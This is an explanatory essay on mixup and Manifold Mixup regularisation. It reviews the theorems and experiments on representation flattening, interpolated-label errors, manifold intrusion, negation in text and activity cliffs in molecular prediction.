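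The experiments with narrow layers are better evidence. One network had a 12-unit layer after three wide ones, and mixing was done only there. The largest singular value fell modestly, from 50.08 to 43.44, while most of the others became much smaller. In a 30-unit version, the largest value fell only from 14.68 to 14.43, and most of the others again shrank a lot. The corollary would have allowed 21 free directions in the 30-unit layer, so training flattened the classes more than the theorem requires. In the 12-unit network, the singular values for all classes combined showed no clear change, which suggests that variation decreased within classes but not between them. The effect was weaker when the narrow layer came right after the first hidden layer.

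Manifold Mixup can flatten representations even when the labels cannot all be made consistent. With a two-unit layer and five or ten digit classes, some of the lines between classes have to cross or overlap, but Manifold Mixup still produced much tighter clusters than ordinary training.

The blocked-gradient test on CIFAR-10 suggests that moving the representations also improves accuracy. When the mixing loss could no longer move them, Manifold Mixup lost nearly three quarters of its advantage over ordinary training, though the lower layers also received fewer updates.

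The training losses also suggest that training makes the interpolated labels fit better, as the defence of hidden mixing predicts. The loss was highest with blocked gradients, second highest with input mixup, and lowest with mixing at the deepest layer tested. For a given α, the labels have the same average entropy in every case, so a lower loss means a closer fit to them.

### Is mixing the cause?

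The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, in the blog post *Manifold mixup: degeneracy?*, doubts that the theorem explains the flattening. He works through a simple case with squared error and a linear output G directly above the mix. Write F for the layers below, and let r = y − G(F(x)) and r′ = y′ − G(F(x′)) be the errors on the two original examples. Since G is linear, the error on the mix is

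$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda) r'.$$

Once the network fits both original examples, this loss is zero for every λ. Its gradient vanishes, so training does not push F towards a space where interpolation is meaningful.

In the case Cho calculates, ordinary training and hidden mixing have exactly the same perfect solutions, so the corollary holds for both. Any linear output that fits every training label exactly must ignore any variation left within a class.

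The two methods differ during training. If λ = 0.75, r = 0.4 and r′ = 0, the mixed error is 0.3, and the gradient changes the representation of x′ even though the network already predicted x′ correctly. Cho finds it a mystery why such cross-updates should help on new data. But his case leaves out the nonlinear layers that usually sit above the mix. With those layers, ordinary training constrains only the original examples, while mixing also constrains the points between them, so it may well cause extra flattening.

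Ordinary training also flattens the representations in the last layer. Late in training, the representations of each class gather around their average, and the class averages form a regular simplex, with equal lengths and equal angles between them. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. The resulting arrangement is close to the one constructed in the proof of Theorem 1.

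*Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) examined how input mixup changes last-layer representations, using two kinds of network and three image data sets. Mixes of two images from the same class gathered at the corners of the simplex. Mixes from different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundaries, with even mixes near the middle. In networks trained without mixing, the region between the corners was noisy. So training on mixed raw inputs is enough to arrange mixed examples in an orderly way in the last layer.

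That place is the simple average of the two corners only when the network trains with squared error. With cross-entropy, softmax makes the relationship nonlinear. The two class scores must be equal to predict 50/50, differ by ln 3 (about 1.1) to predict 75/25, and differ by about 4.6 to predict 99/1. Most values of λ therefore need only a small difference, which helps explain why Fisher and colleagues saw the mixes cluster near the middle of the channels.

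They also derive the best possible last-layer representations, assuming that the classifier's weights form a simplex. Same-class mixes should all land on one point per class, whatever λ is, and different-class mixes should be combinations of the two classes' weight vectors that vary with λ. But the model lets the representation be chosen freely for every combination of two classes and a ratio. That assumption rules out conflicts from the start, so the result doesn't show whether real networks avoid them. *SAMix* (2025), a method for networks that learn one task after another, draws on this work and credits the geometry with a smoother separation between classes.

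The effect of input mixup on the layers in between is less clear. Fisher and colleagues traced mixes of two pairs of images through a network and suggested that input mixup makes earlier layers behave as if trained with Manifold Mixup. Chaudhry, Jayasumana and colleagues (2022), in *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?*, used held-out images to compare each layer's representation of a mixed image with the mix of its representations of the two originals. They found, however, that input mixup made several middle layers less linear than ordinary training did, although it made the first and last layers more linear. Their measurement deserves more weight because it covers a whole test set rather than two pairs, but the main result comes from networks trained on only 250 labelled images. If the result holds more widely, we can't rely on input mixup to make the middle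 layers more linear for hidden mixing.

### Consistent labels can still be wrong

The proof of Theorem 1 does not depend on the labels being correct. The theorem still holds if we shuffle the training labels at random, provided that no two identical inputs get different labels. An unlimited network can map each example to the point for whatever class it has been given.

The theorem also covers only the training examples. The layer that computes |x − 1| made the labels for 0, 1 and 2 consistent. But if class 2 extends only from 0.9 to 1.1, an unseen input at 0.8 belongs to class 1, and its representation is 0.2, where the interpolated label is 80% class 2. The network would misclassify this input despite fitting every mixed label perfectly, much as the ideal angle mixing misplaced the boundary for rotated images.

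One possible defence of hidden mixing is that flattening also pulls unseen examples towards their own class, so few real inputs end up in between. Verma and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 test images by their nearest neighbours among the learned features. The error was 6.09% with ordinary training, 5.54% with input mixup and 5.16% with Manifold Mixup. Unseen images seem to land near the right class slightly more often with Manifold Mixup, but about one in twenty still has the wrong neighbours.

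A network can also make its labels consistent by relying on the wrong feature. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove for input mixup that any classifier g satisfies

$$\ell(g) \ge \ell_{\min} + c \sum_{y_1, y_2} \pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)\ \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[\mathrm{Var}(g(\tilde{x}) \mid y_1, y_2, \lambda)\big],$$

where ℓ_min is the lowest possible loss, c is a positive constant and π(y) is the frequency of class y. The sum measures how much predictions vary among mixes with the same two classes and the same ratio. To get a low loss, a network has to treat all 75/25 mixes of a cat and a dog nearly alike. The easiest way is to use whatever varies least within each class, which may be the background and not the animal. For linear models with two classes, they prove that the weight on the more variable features goes to zero as the variation of the stable feature does.

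Chidambaram and Ge tested this by giving each MNIST digit a faint background colour that matched its class, then reassigning the colours in the test set. A two-layer network trained with input mixup had a high test error at every α they tried, including α = 0, which is ordinary training without weight decay. Ordinary training with weight decay did much better. Mixing therefore failed to prevent the shortcut but did not necessarily create it. Hidden mixing might be more exposed to this problem, since the lower layers can learn to pass on only the stable feature, but Chidambaram and Ge did not test it.

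Flattening can also discard information useful later. In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) studied networks that learn to place similar images close together, and tested them on classes absent from training. On one benchmark, the networks trained on 100 classes of birds and then grouped images of 100 other classes. Inspired by the flattening result, Roth and colleagues measured how compressed the learned representations were, and found that strong compression was associated with worse performance on the new classes. This is a correlation across many training methods, but it has a plausible explanation. Wing colour might vary within every bird class in the training set, so a flattened representation would ignore it, even if it were the only visible difference between two of the new classes.

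## When does the interpolated label contradict the true label?

Guo and colleagues gave an example of an 8 labelled half 1 and half 5. They also gave a short proof that, when inputs are mixed, some interpolated labels must be wrong.

### When the mix is a valid example

The first of the proof's two assumptions, Hypothesis 1, is that every point x on the data manifold M has exactly one label. To compare these labels with soft ones, let G(x) be a function that outputs class probabilities. G assigns probability 1 to the correct class on M and can output any class probabilities elsewhere.

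Hypothesis 2 is what input mixup takes for granted. It holds that there is a set Λ of mixing ratios for which

$$G(\lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2) = \lambda G(x_1) + (1-\lambda)G(x_2)$$

for every λ in Λ and every pair of valid examples with different labels. The same Λ has to work for all pairs.

According to Lemma 1, Hypothesis 2 fails if any pair has a mix on M for some λ in Λ strictly between 0 and 1. The proof takes four steps:

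1. The two examples have different labels, so G(x₁) and G(x₂) are two different hard labels.
2. Both weights are positive, so the right-hand side spreads its weight over two classes.
3. The mix is on M, so by Hypothesis 1 it has a single label, and the left-hand side is a hard label.
4. A hard label can't equal a label that is spread over two classes.

For the digits 1, 5 and 8, the left-hand side is (0, 0, 1) and the right-hand side is (0.5, 0.5, 0). But the proof doesn't depend on the mix being an 8. A mix that was clearly a 1 would also violate Hypothesis 2. The mix doesn't have to match a training example either, because M contains all valid examples, including those nobody has collected.

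In a footnote, Guo and colleagues ask for the collision to happen over a range of ratios, such as 0.48 to 0.52, rather than at a single one. A collision at one ratio is enough to break the equation, but training draws the ratio λ from a continuous distribution, so the probability of drawing that exact value is zero.

Lemma 1 relies heavily on Hypothesis 1, which excludes ambiguous inputs. For example, some scrawled digits look like a 1 to half of all readers and like a 7 to the other half, and a soft label might suit them well.

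Read strictly, Lemma 1 also counts a very large number of labels as wrong. A photograph of a cat with 1% of a dog blended in is presumably still a valid photograph of a cat, so the label "99% cat, 1% dog" is wrong. When α is small, most mixes lie close to one of the two examples, and many of their labels may be slightly wrong in this way. Lemma 1 does not distinguish these small errors from the case where the mixed image is an 8 and its label puts no weight on 8.

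### Why would wrong labels cause underfitting?

Suppose a mix of a 1 and a 5 coincides with a real 8 from the training set, and the network is trained on both equally often. Its best single prediction is the average of their labels, 50% for 8 and 25% each for 1 and 5. The loss on the real 8 is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and a larger network or longer training would not lower it.

Guo and colleagues make the general argument with two sets of functions, those the network can compute and those that label every valid example correctly. Without mixing, the two sets overlap widely, so many functions fit the training data, and some of them do badly on new data. Mixing rules out some of the functions the network could otherwise learn. If no mix collides with a valid example, this shrinks the overlap and reduces overfitting. If a mix does collide with one, no function can satisfy both the mixed label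 and the true one, so the overlap is empty and the network underfits.

An empty overlap makes some error unavoidable, but the error could be tiny. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that on a finite training set, a mix with a randomly drawn ratio has zero probability of landing exactly on another example. A function that can jump abruptly could give the real 8 its hard label and everything around it the interpolated ones. They prove that input mixup always fits the original examples if such functions are allowed.

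Because a real network's output changes continuously, a mixed sample can cause a conflict by landing near a real example of a third class, even if it doesn't match it exactly. If L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, a serious conflict requires a distance far below 1/L. Chidambaram and colleagues mixed samples of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 almost half and half, then measured the distance from each mix to the nearest example of a third class. The smallest distances were between 11 and 22, far too large to force a conflict in a deep network. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore question Guo and colleagues' suggestion that such conflicts explain why strong mixing lowers accuracy on these benchmarks.

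I would read this as evidence against underfitting, but not as evidence that the labels were right.

 

The samples contained only a fifth of the data, and the distances covered only classes other than the two being mixed. A mix can look like an 8 to any reader and still be far, in pixel space, from every 8 in the sample. The network can then fit the training data perfectly, including the mix's interpolated label, and still learn the wrong label for a valid 8 that might turn up in new data.

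Small tabular data sets give more direct evidence of harm. In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) ran input mixup on 38 data sets with at most 20 features and more than two classes. They then repeated the training without any mix whose nearest real example belonged to neither source class. Accuracy rose by more than one percentage point on 24 data sets and changed by at most one point on the other 14. Wrong labels are the obvious explanation, but dropping these mixes also reduces the total amount of mixing, which might account for some of the gain.

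### Inside and outside intrusion

Kong and colleagues, who mix sentence vectors and decode the results, distinguish outside intrusion, where the mix belongs to neither source class (like the 8 made from a 1 and a 5), from inside intrusion, where it belongs to one of them.

Both kinds of intrusion occurred even in lopsided mixes. One mix was 90% a question about which state has a certain motto (a location) and 10% a question about Elvis Presley's age at death (a number). It decoded to a question about the motto of the US Air Force, which is outside intrusion because the answer is a description, neither a location nor a number. Another mix was 90% a question about the speed of horses at the Kentucky Derby and 10% a question about the meaning of "Phi Beta Kappa". It decoded to a question about the speed of taxis in New York, which is inside intrusion because the answer is a number, as it was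 for the horses.

The two kinds differ greatly in how much they can raise the loss under the true label. A network that fits the interpolated label exactly gives the true class the same probability as the label does. For the taxi question that is 90%, so the loss under the true label is only 0.11. If the same mix had decoded to a request for a description, the true class would have had 10% and the loss would have been 2.30. In outside intrusion the interpolated label gives the true class no weight, so the loss under the true label grows without limit as the fit improves.

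Sohn and colleagues use "manifold intrusion" only for collisions with a third class. They credit that definition to Guo and colleagues, but Lemma 1 also covers inside intrusions. So when Sohn and colleagues removed the intruding mixes, they left the inside intrusions in place.

The strict definition also makes intrusions hard to count. If every question has exactly one class, every sentence decoded from a mix of two classes is an intrusion of one kind or the other. A judge can accept a label such as "90% number" only by tolerating a small mismatch, so the measured intrusion rate depends on the judge's tolerance.

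### Two examples of the same class

When both examples belong to class A, the interpolated label is 100% A. This is correct if the region that A occupies is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Otherwise the segment may pass through another class. For example, the class of abnormal body temperatures includes both 34 °C and 40 °C, but their average, 37 °C, is normal.

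Lemma 1 doesn't cover this case because it requires two different labels. The mix is still an outside intrusion, and it is severe because the label puts all its weight on one wrong class.

Sohn and colleagues analyze input mixing with class A at −1 and 1 and class B at 0, the same arrangement as the points 0, 1 and 2 in Chidambaram and colleagues' example. For a classifier with one adjustable parameter, squared error and uniform λ, Sohn and colleagues calculate a margin of 7/16 when all pairs are mixed. The margin is 1/2, the largest possible, when only pairs from different classes are mixed, so mixing same-class pairs reduces it slightly in this example.

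Mixing two examples of the same class can cause intrusion when that class surrounds another or lies on both sides of it. Guo and colleagues expected that allowing same-class pairs would make intrusion less likely, which is reasonable if each class forms one compact region. In a problem with only two classes, same-class pairs are the only possible source of outside intrusion. Sohn and colleagues built a two-class data set in which each class consists of two circles, and input mixup scored about 34 percentage points below ordinary training on it. Inside intrusion may also have contributed to that gap.

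### How wrong is the label?

To measure the size of the error, Liu and colleagues compare whole distributions, again for input mixing. Let f_j(x) be the true probability of class j at x. At the mixed point x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′, the true label is f(x̃), and the interpolated label is

$$\tilde{p} = \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(x').$$

The total variation (TV) between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If x is a cat, x′ is a dog, λ = 0.7 and the mix is truly a cat, the interpolated label is (0.7, 0.3) and the true label is (1, 0), so their TV is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

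Liu and colleagues then reduce each distribution to its most likely class. They call the interpolated label noisy if its most likely class, ŷ, differs from the true most likely class, y\*. Their Theorem 5.1 states that for fixed x, x′ and λ,

$$\Pr(\hat{y} \neq y^*) \;\ge\; \mathrm{TV}(\tilde{p}, f(\tilde{x})) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_j \big| f_j(\tilde{x}) - [(1-\lambda)f_j(x) + \lambda f_j(x')] \big|.$$

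The last part swaps λ and 1 − λ. Since x has weight λ in the mix, f_j(x) should have weight λ too, as it does where Liu and colleagues define the interpolated label. In the cat example, the printed expression is ½ × |1 − 0.3| = 0.35, which is more than the total variation it is supposed to bound from below. With the correct weights, it is 0.15. The proof in the appendix repeats the swap.

The first inequality has a more serious problem. Its proof relies on the coupling inequality, which says that if we draw one label at random from each of two distributions, the draws differ with a probability of at least the total variation, however they are linked. But ŷ and y\* are the most likely classes, not random draws. They are fixed once x, x′ and λ are fixed, so the probability that they differ is either 0 or 1. In the cat example both are "cat", so the probability is 0, although the total variation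 is 0.3. The appendix wrongly equates the total variation between the two most likely labels, which is 0 here, with the total variation between the full distributions.

The theorem holds if we sample the labels instead. Suppose we label the mix a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. If the mix is certainly a cat, the sampled label is wrong 30% of the time. Sampling is also closer to training, because cross-entropy treats a 70/30 label as two hard labels with weights 0.7 and 0.3.

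Liu and colleagues distinguish three cases, assuming that each original example certainly has its label. If the mix belongs to neither source class, the label is always wrong, even when both sources share a class. If the sources differ and the mix belongs to one of them, the chance of a wrong label depends on λ. If both sources and the mix all belong to the same class, the label is correct. With 70% of the weight on the first source, the cases work out as follows:

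| Source classes | True class of the mix | Chance that a sampled label is wrong | Most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 0.3 | Right |
| A and B | B | 0.7 | Wrong |
| A and B | C | 1 | Wrong |
| A and A | A | 0 | Right |
| A and A | B | 1 | Wrong |

Liu and colleagues conclude that some labels must be noisy unless the class probabilities are linear. This is true of sampled labels, but the most likely label can be right without linearity. Suppose the true class switches from A to B halfway between the two examples. The most likely label is then right for every mixing ratio λ except 1/2, where the two classes tie, while a sampled label is wrong a quarter of the time if λ is uniform.

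An interpolated label can therefore favour the right class and still be much too uncertain. Sohn and colleagues show that this uncertainty can matter even when no third class lies between the two being mixed. They put three classes at (−5, 5), (5, 5) and (−5, −5) and trained a linear softmax classifier with input mixup. Linear labels left one class with a much smaller margin than ordinary training did. Labels that followed a steep S-shaped curve in λ, giving 98% where the linear rule gives 60%, produced the largest possible margin. The S-shaped labels were often, but not reliably, better than linear ones in a wider test. On 160 small data sets, with third-class collisions removed, they gave higher accuracy on 87, the same on 23 and lower on 50.

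### Numerical targets

If the target is a number, the shape of the function determines the error. A function f is strongly convex with constant ρ > 0 if it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative ρ. Liu and colleagues note that the interpolated label then exceeds the true value by

$$Z \;\ge\; \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2.$$

For f(x) = x², ρ is 2 and the bound is exact. Mixing x = 0 and x′ = 4 equally gives the point 2, whose true value is 4. The interpolated label is the average of 0 and 16, which is 8, so the error is 4. For the closer pair 0 and 2, the error is 1. Halving the distance divides the error by four, and for a given pair the error is largest at an even mix.

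These errors also all have the same sign, so they don't cancel out when the network averages over many mixes. Liu and colleagues therefore analyse the effect of label noise over training without the usual assumption that it averages to zero.

The bound doesn't transfer directly to classification. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so it can't be strongly convex over the whole space. Along a line from one class to another, it typically follows an S-shaped curve that bends upwards and then downwards. The interpolated label is then too high on one side and too low on the other. The error also can't exceed 1, however far apart the examples are.

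A matching upper bound does apply to probabilities. If the second derivative along the line is at most M in absolute value, the error is at most (M/2)λ(1 − λ)‖x − x′‖². Mixing close neighbours is therefore fairly safe where the class probabilities change gradually. Near an abrupt boundary, M is very large, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

### What carries over to hidden layers?

Lemma 1 also holds for hidden representations under the added assumption that the layer never maps two inputs of different classes to the same vector. Each vector that the layer computes from a valid input then has exactly one label, and the four steps of the proof apply unchanged.

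A layer that discards information can violate this assumption. If three quarters of the inputs that produce a certain vector are cats and the rest are dogs, the label "75% cat, 25% dog" is correct for that vector. The corrected version of Theorem 5.1 allows for this because it works with probabilities, but it still needs a true label at the mixed vector.

The underfitting argument carries over less well, because training moves both the mix and the vectors it might collide with. A flexible enough network can remove every conflict among its training examples, by the zero-loss theorem of Verma and colleagues, so the two sets of functions can overlap. But a real network may not be that flexible, and the training loss doesn't measure collisions with examples outside the training set.

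Moving the representations can also make a wrong label correct. Suppose again that f(x) = x², and that a hidden layer computes h = x². The inputs 0 and 4 become 0 and 16, and their even mix is h = 8. This is the representation of x ≈ 2.83, whose true value is 8, which matches the interpolated label. Input mixing had an error of 4 for the same pair. The target is linear in h, so every mix of hidden representations has the right label.

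Distances are harder to interpret in a hidden layer. One layer can halve all its vectors and the next can double them without changing any prediction. We can therefore learn little from a gap of 11 between a mix and the nearest real vector unless we know how sensitive the upper layers are.

Many mixed vectors match no input, and Lemma 1 doesn't apply to them. Guo and colleagues ran one short test that bears on how often this happens. Their method AdaMixUp, which learns mixing ratios meant to avoid intrusion, includes a discriminator that tries to tell mixes from real examples. When they mixed raw images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the discriminator's loss was at most 0.003. When they mixed just before the final softmax layer instead, the loss rose to about 0.49, and classification error rose from 3.52% to 4.94% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.97% to 22.21% on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues suggest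 that images may be harder to tell apart in the hidden space, so the method could not find ratios that avoided the manifold.

The discriminator's design may also explain its high loss. Its last step is a logistic regression, which computes a linear score, and the linear score of a mix is the average of its two sources' scores. If the mix was fed directly into that step, the discriminator would have separated mixes from real vectors poorly even if there had been a wide gap between them. The high loss is therefore weak evidence that hidden mixes collide with real examples.

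## What happens when a small change flips the true label?

"The film is good" and "the film is not good" differ by one word and have opposite labels. The sentiment doesn't change gradually between them, because a sentence either contains "not" or doesn't. When the true label does change gradually between two examples, the soft label's error is small if the examples are close together, but when the label jumps, the error depends on where the jump occurs and not on how close the examples are.

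### The error for a label that jumps

Mix an example of class A with one of class B, and let s = 1 − λ be the position of the mix on the line between them, from 0 at the first example to 1 at the second. Suppose that every point before position t truly belongs to A and every point after it to B. The interpolated label gives B a weight of s. Before t, B's true weight is 0, so the gap between the two labels (their total variation) is s. After t, B's true weight is 1 and the gap is 1 − s. If λ is uniform, so is s, and the average gap is

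$$\int_0^t s\,ds + \int_t^1 (1-s)\,ds = \frac{t^2}{2} + \frac{(1-t)^2}{2} = \frac14 + \left(t-\frac12\right)^2.$$

The majority class of the interpolated label changes at s = 1/2, while the true class changes at t. The two classes disagree between those positions, a share |t − 1/2| of all mixes.

When λ is uniform and the true label jumps at t = 0.5, the average gap between a linear label and the true label is 0.25, and the majority class is wrong for 0% of mixes. If the jump is at t = 0.1, the average gap is 0.41 and the majority class is wrong for 40% of mixes. An average gap of 0.25 is the smallest a linear label can have, wherever the jump is.

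Other choices of α change these figures, because they change how many mixes fall near the middle:

| α | Average gap, t = 0.5 | Average gap, t = 0.1 | Wrong majority, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 1 (uniform λ) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 47% |

Manifold Mixup did best on three of its four image benchmarks with α = 2, which is the worst row in the table. So either the true label in those benchmarks rarely flips far from the midpoint between two examples, or the benefits of strong mixing outweigh the damage from wrong labels.

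The calculation holds for both raw inputs and hidden representations. In a hidden layer, though, t depends on the network, so training can change it.

Fine-grained image classes show why t might be far from 0.5. Suppose two species of bird look the same except that one has a white wing bar. Input mixup of a barred and an unbarred bird in the same pose gives a bird with a faint bar. If people can see the bar once it reaches 20% of its normal contrast, they will name the barred species from there on, so t = 0.2. The average gap is then 0.34, and the majority class is wrong for 30% of the mixes. When a label depends on whether a feature is present, rather than how much of it there is, t will often be far from 0.5. Jin and colleagues list SnapMix, a method made for fine-grained images that mixes in proportion to semantic content.

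### Rotated digits

Verma and colleagues idealised hidden mixing by averaging the true angles of rendered images, which comes close to a controlled test of an off-centre jump. Their two tests with angle labels are Tasks A and B in the table. In a third, Task C, the label is whether the digit is a 1 or a 7, regardless of its angle. The training images cover the same angles as in Tasks A and B, and the test images have angles between −30° and 30°.

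| Task | Test labels | Ordinary training | Input mixup | Mixing the true factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 from −30° to −10°, 1 from 10° to 30° | 1.60% | 0.00% | 94.77% |
| B | 0 from −30° to −20°, 1 from −10° to 30° | 21.25% | 18.40% | 84.02% |
| C | Digit 1 or digit 7 | 63.05% | 66.09% | 99.06% |

Accuracy is highest on Task C, the task where mixing angles can't flip the label. Two 1s at −60° and 60° average to an upright 1, so the label "1" is still correct.

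Task B's boundary is off-centre, somewhere between −20° and −10°. By a calculation that is not in the paper, a classifier that switches labels at 2.5°, midway between the average training angles of −60° and 65°, would score 84.4% if the two classes are equally common. The measured score was 84.02%. If the test angles were instead drawn evenly, 80% of them would have label 1 and the predicted score would be 75%.

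The match is only suggestive, because no single boundary fits both tasks. A boundary near 2.8° would reproduce the Task B result exactly but give 100% on Task A. Reproducing the Task A result would require a boundary about 12° from zero, on either side.

The step calculation gives similar results. For a pair at the two average angles, which are 125° apart, the Task B boundary lies at a t between 0.32 and 0.40, and the majority class is wrong for 10% to 18% of mixes. For Task A, the majority class is wrong for at most 10% of mixes, and for none if the boundary is at 2.5°. The average gap is between 0.25 and 0.28 for both tasks. So accuracy may depend more on where the majority class changes than on the size of the average gap.

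Ordinary training and input mixup score near zero on Task A, where guessing would give 50%, so those networks reliably predicted the wrong label for the middle angles. The reason is unclear, which makes these two columns a poor guide to how much mixing the factors helps.

### Negation

Text has no intermediate values like the angles a digit can take. wordMixup averages the word vectors of two sentences position by position. In an even mix of "the film is good" and "the film is not good", the first three vectors stay the same. The fourth is half "good" and half "not". The fifth is "good" at half its normal length, because the shorter sentence is padded with zeros there. The label is half positive and half negative, but we can't check it because the mix doesn't correspond to any sentence. The step calculation applies only if we decide which sentence each mix should count as.

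Pairs from the same class can do worse, as four constructed sentences show. Each begins "the film is" and ends with one of these combinations:

| | good | bad |
|---|---|---|
| really | Positive | Negative |
| not | Negative | Positive |

In an even mix of the two positive sentences, "really good" and "not bad", the fourth vector is half "really" and half "not", and the fifth is half "good" and half "bad". An even mix of the two negative sentences, "not good" and "really bad", gives exactly the same vectors. The same point therefore gets the label 100% positive from one pair and 100% negative from the other. This is a sentence version of the four-point conflict of Chidambaram and colleagues. The best prediction at that point is 50/50, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the word vectors are fixed, training cannot lower that loss.

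Mixing deeper in the network can remove this conflict. The earlier layers may already have combined "not" with the word after it, so the two positive sentences can be close together and far from the negative ones. That is a good reason to mix text in the upper half of BERT, as TMix does, but mixing there only works if the network handles the negation correctly. If it places an unseen "not good" sentence among the positive ones, consistent labels on the training data won't help.

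Chen and colleagues tested TMix on four ordinary benchmarks: AG News, DBpedia, Yahoo! Answers and IMDB film reviews. The first three classify text by topic, so adding "not" rarely changes the label. Film reviews contain plenty of negation, but a single accuracy figure for all of them can't show how well TMix handles it.

Contrast sets would be a better test. They consist of existing test examples that people have edited slightly, usually so that the true label changes. Counterfactually edited text is training data edited in the same way. In natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing a single word can also flip many of the labels. For example, "a man is asleep" follows from "a man is asleep on a bench", but "a man is not asleep" contradicts it. A search found no study that trained a model with hidden mixing and interpolated labels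 and then tested it on any of these three, though one may exist.

The closest match is *Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation* (2021), which introduces CMIX. This method mixes the hidden states of two texts to make "counterfactual representations", a cheaper substitute for human edits. CMIX does not mix the labels, partly so that it can use unlabelled text. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether a 50/50 label suits a mix of "good" and "not good".

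### Activity cliffs

The same problem occurs in chemistry. Chemists call two very similar molecules an activity cliff when they differ greatly in how strongly they act on a biological target. *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* (Dablander, Hanser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inhibitors of factor Xa, an enzyme involved in blood clotting. One has a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) where the other has only a hydrogen atom, and it is almost 1,000 times as potent. A small change can have this effect if it alters the molecule's shape or makes it bind to the target in a different way. *Data set of activity cliffs with single-atom modification* (Hu and Bajorath, 2020) describes more than 1,500 cliffs where the two molecules differ only in the type or position of a single atom.

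Models usually predict potency on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 1,000 is a difference of 3. If two molecules differ by that much, an even mix of them gets a target 1.5 from each, or a factor of about 32. If the true value jumped from one molecule's potency to the other's at λ = 0.5, the average error over uniform λ would be 0.75, or a factor of about 5.6. The jump is an assumption because, as with text, there is no real example in between: no molecule has a group halfway between a hydrogen atom and a hydroxyl group.

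Random pairing seldom produces such a mix. Suppose a data set has n examples and P cliff pairs, and each pass through the data (an epoch) mixes every example once with a random partner. The expected number of mixes per epoch that join the two sides of a cliff is then 2P/n. Dablander and colleagues count a pair as a cliff if the two molecules share a structural core and differ in activity by a factor of at least 100. Applied to their three data sets, the formula gives:

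| Target | Molecules | Cliff pairs | Share of all pairs | Cliff mixes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor Xa | 3,605 | 1,896 | 1 in 3,400 | 1.05 |
| SARS-CoV-2 main protease | 1,924 | 521 | 1 in 3,600 | 0.54 |
| Dopamine receptor D2 | 6,333 | 461 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.15 |

Even for factor Xa, where cliffs are most common, only about one of the 3,605 mixes in each epoch joins a cliff pair. The expected number is also one per epoch for a text data set of any size in which every sentence has one edited twin with the opposite label, because P is then n/2.

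These rare mixes may not do much harm either. The interpolated label matches the true label at both ends of the line, so a model can fit the mixes and still classify both molecules correctly. An error between the ends matters only if other valid inputs lie there, and a short line has little room for them.

### Long lines between unrelated examples

Nearly every mix joins two unrelated examples, and the longer line between them is more likely to cross a narrow region with another label. Suppose the line between the hidden vectors of two inactive molecules passes through a small region that belongs to an active one. Every mix on this line is labeled "100% inactive". If λ is uniform and the active region takes up a share w of the line, the label is completely wrong for a share w of the mixes, and the average gap is also w. At w = 0.05, the average gap is a fifth of 0.25, the smallest possible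 average for a single jump between two classes. But the labels for those 5% of mixes give the true class no weight, which makes these mixes the outside kind of manifold intrusion.

It is hard to say how often this happens, but many molecules have a cliff nearby. MoleculeACE is the standard benchmark from *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*. In the data behind it, 25% of molecules for the androgen receptor, 36% for cannabinoid receptor 1 and 48% for coagulation factor X belong to at least one cliff, according to a *Correction* to that paper (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2023). These figures can't be compared directly with the pair counts above, which come from different data and may use a different definition of a cliff. They suggest, though, that small regions with a different label are common even where cliff pairs are a tiny share of all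 pairs.

However, a line in a space with hundreds of dimensions can easily miss a small region. In pixel space, the mixes that Chidambaram and colleagues measured all stayed well away from third classes. If training has flattened a hidden layer, its representations vary in fewer directions, so a line between two of them could cross such a region more often. But the lower layers could instead learn to move the region off the line, at least for the training examples.

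Mixing inputs can sharply lower accuracy when the label depends on a small part of the input. In *Graph Mixup with Soft Alignments*, Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used artificial graphs, each made of a large base and a small motif, such as a ring of nodes. The motif alone determines the class. When they matched the nodes of two graphs at random and averaged the graphs, the result could lose the motif. In one example, both graphs contain a ring and their average does not, but its label is still 100% "ring". Training on such mixes lowered accuracy from 91.47% to 52.88% on a three-class task. Random matching also distorts the rest of the graph, so the wrong labels may not account for the whole drop.

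Methods that average one vector per graph don't need to match nodes. Their network processes each graph, including its motif, before the mixing starts. The averaged vector can still be close to the vector of a graph from another class.

### Has anyone tested hidden mixing on activity cliffs?

A search also found no tests of hidden mixing that report the error on cliff molecules separately. Separate reporting matters because an overall score can hide a high error on these molecules. In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) split their data so that cliff pairs often had one molecule in the training set and the other in the test set. On QM9, a large set of small molecules with computed properties, the error was at least 15% higher in the regions with the most severe cliffs than in the smoothest ones. They did not use mixing, and their cliffs are looser than the ones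 above. Even in the most severe group, the average structural similarity of a pair was only about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The main defence of hidden mixing is that training can rearrange the representations. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) tested something closer to this in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* They added losses that pull molecules with similar activity together and push those with different activity apart, and ran them on the 30 data sets of MoleculeACE. The added losses separated the representations by activity much better than the standard loss did, but did not clearly improve the predictions. The best of the added losses had an error of 0.762 on cliff molecules, and the standard loss had an error of 0.677 on the full test sets. Separating representations better by activity therefore need not improve predictions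 at a cliff, though this result is not evidence about mixing itself.

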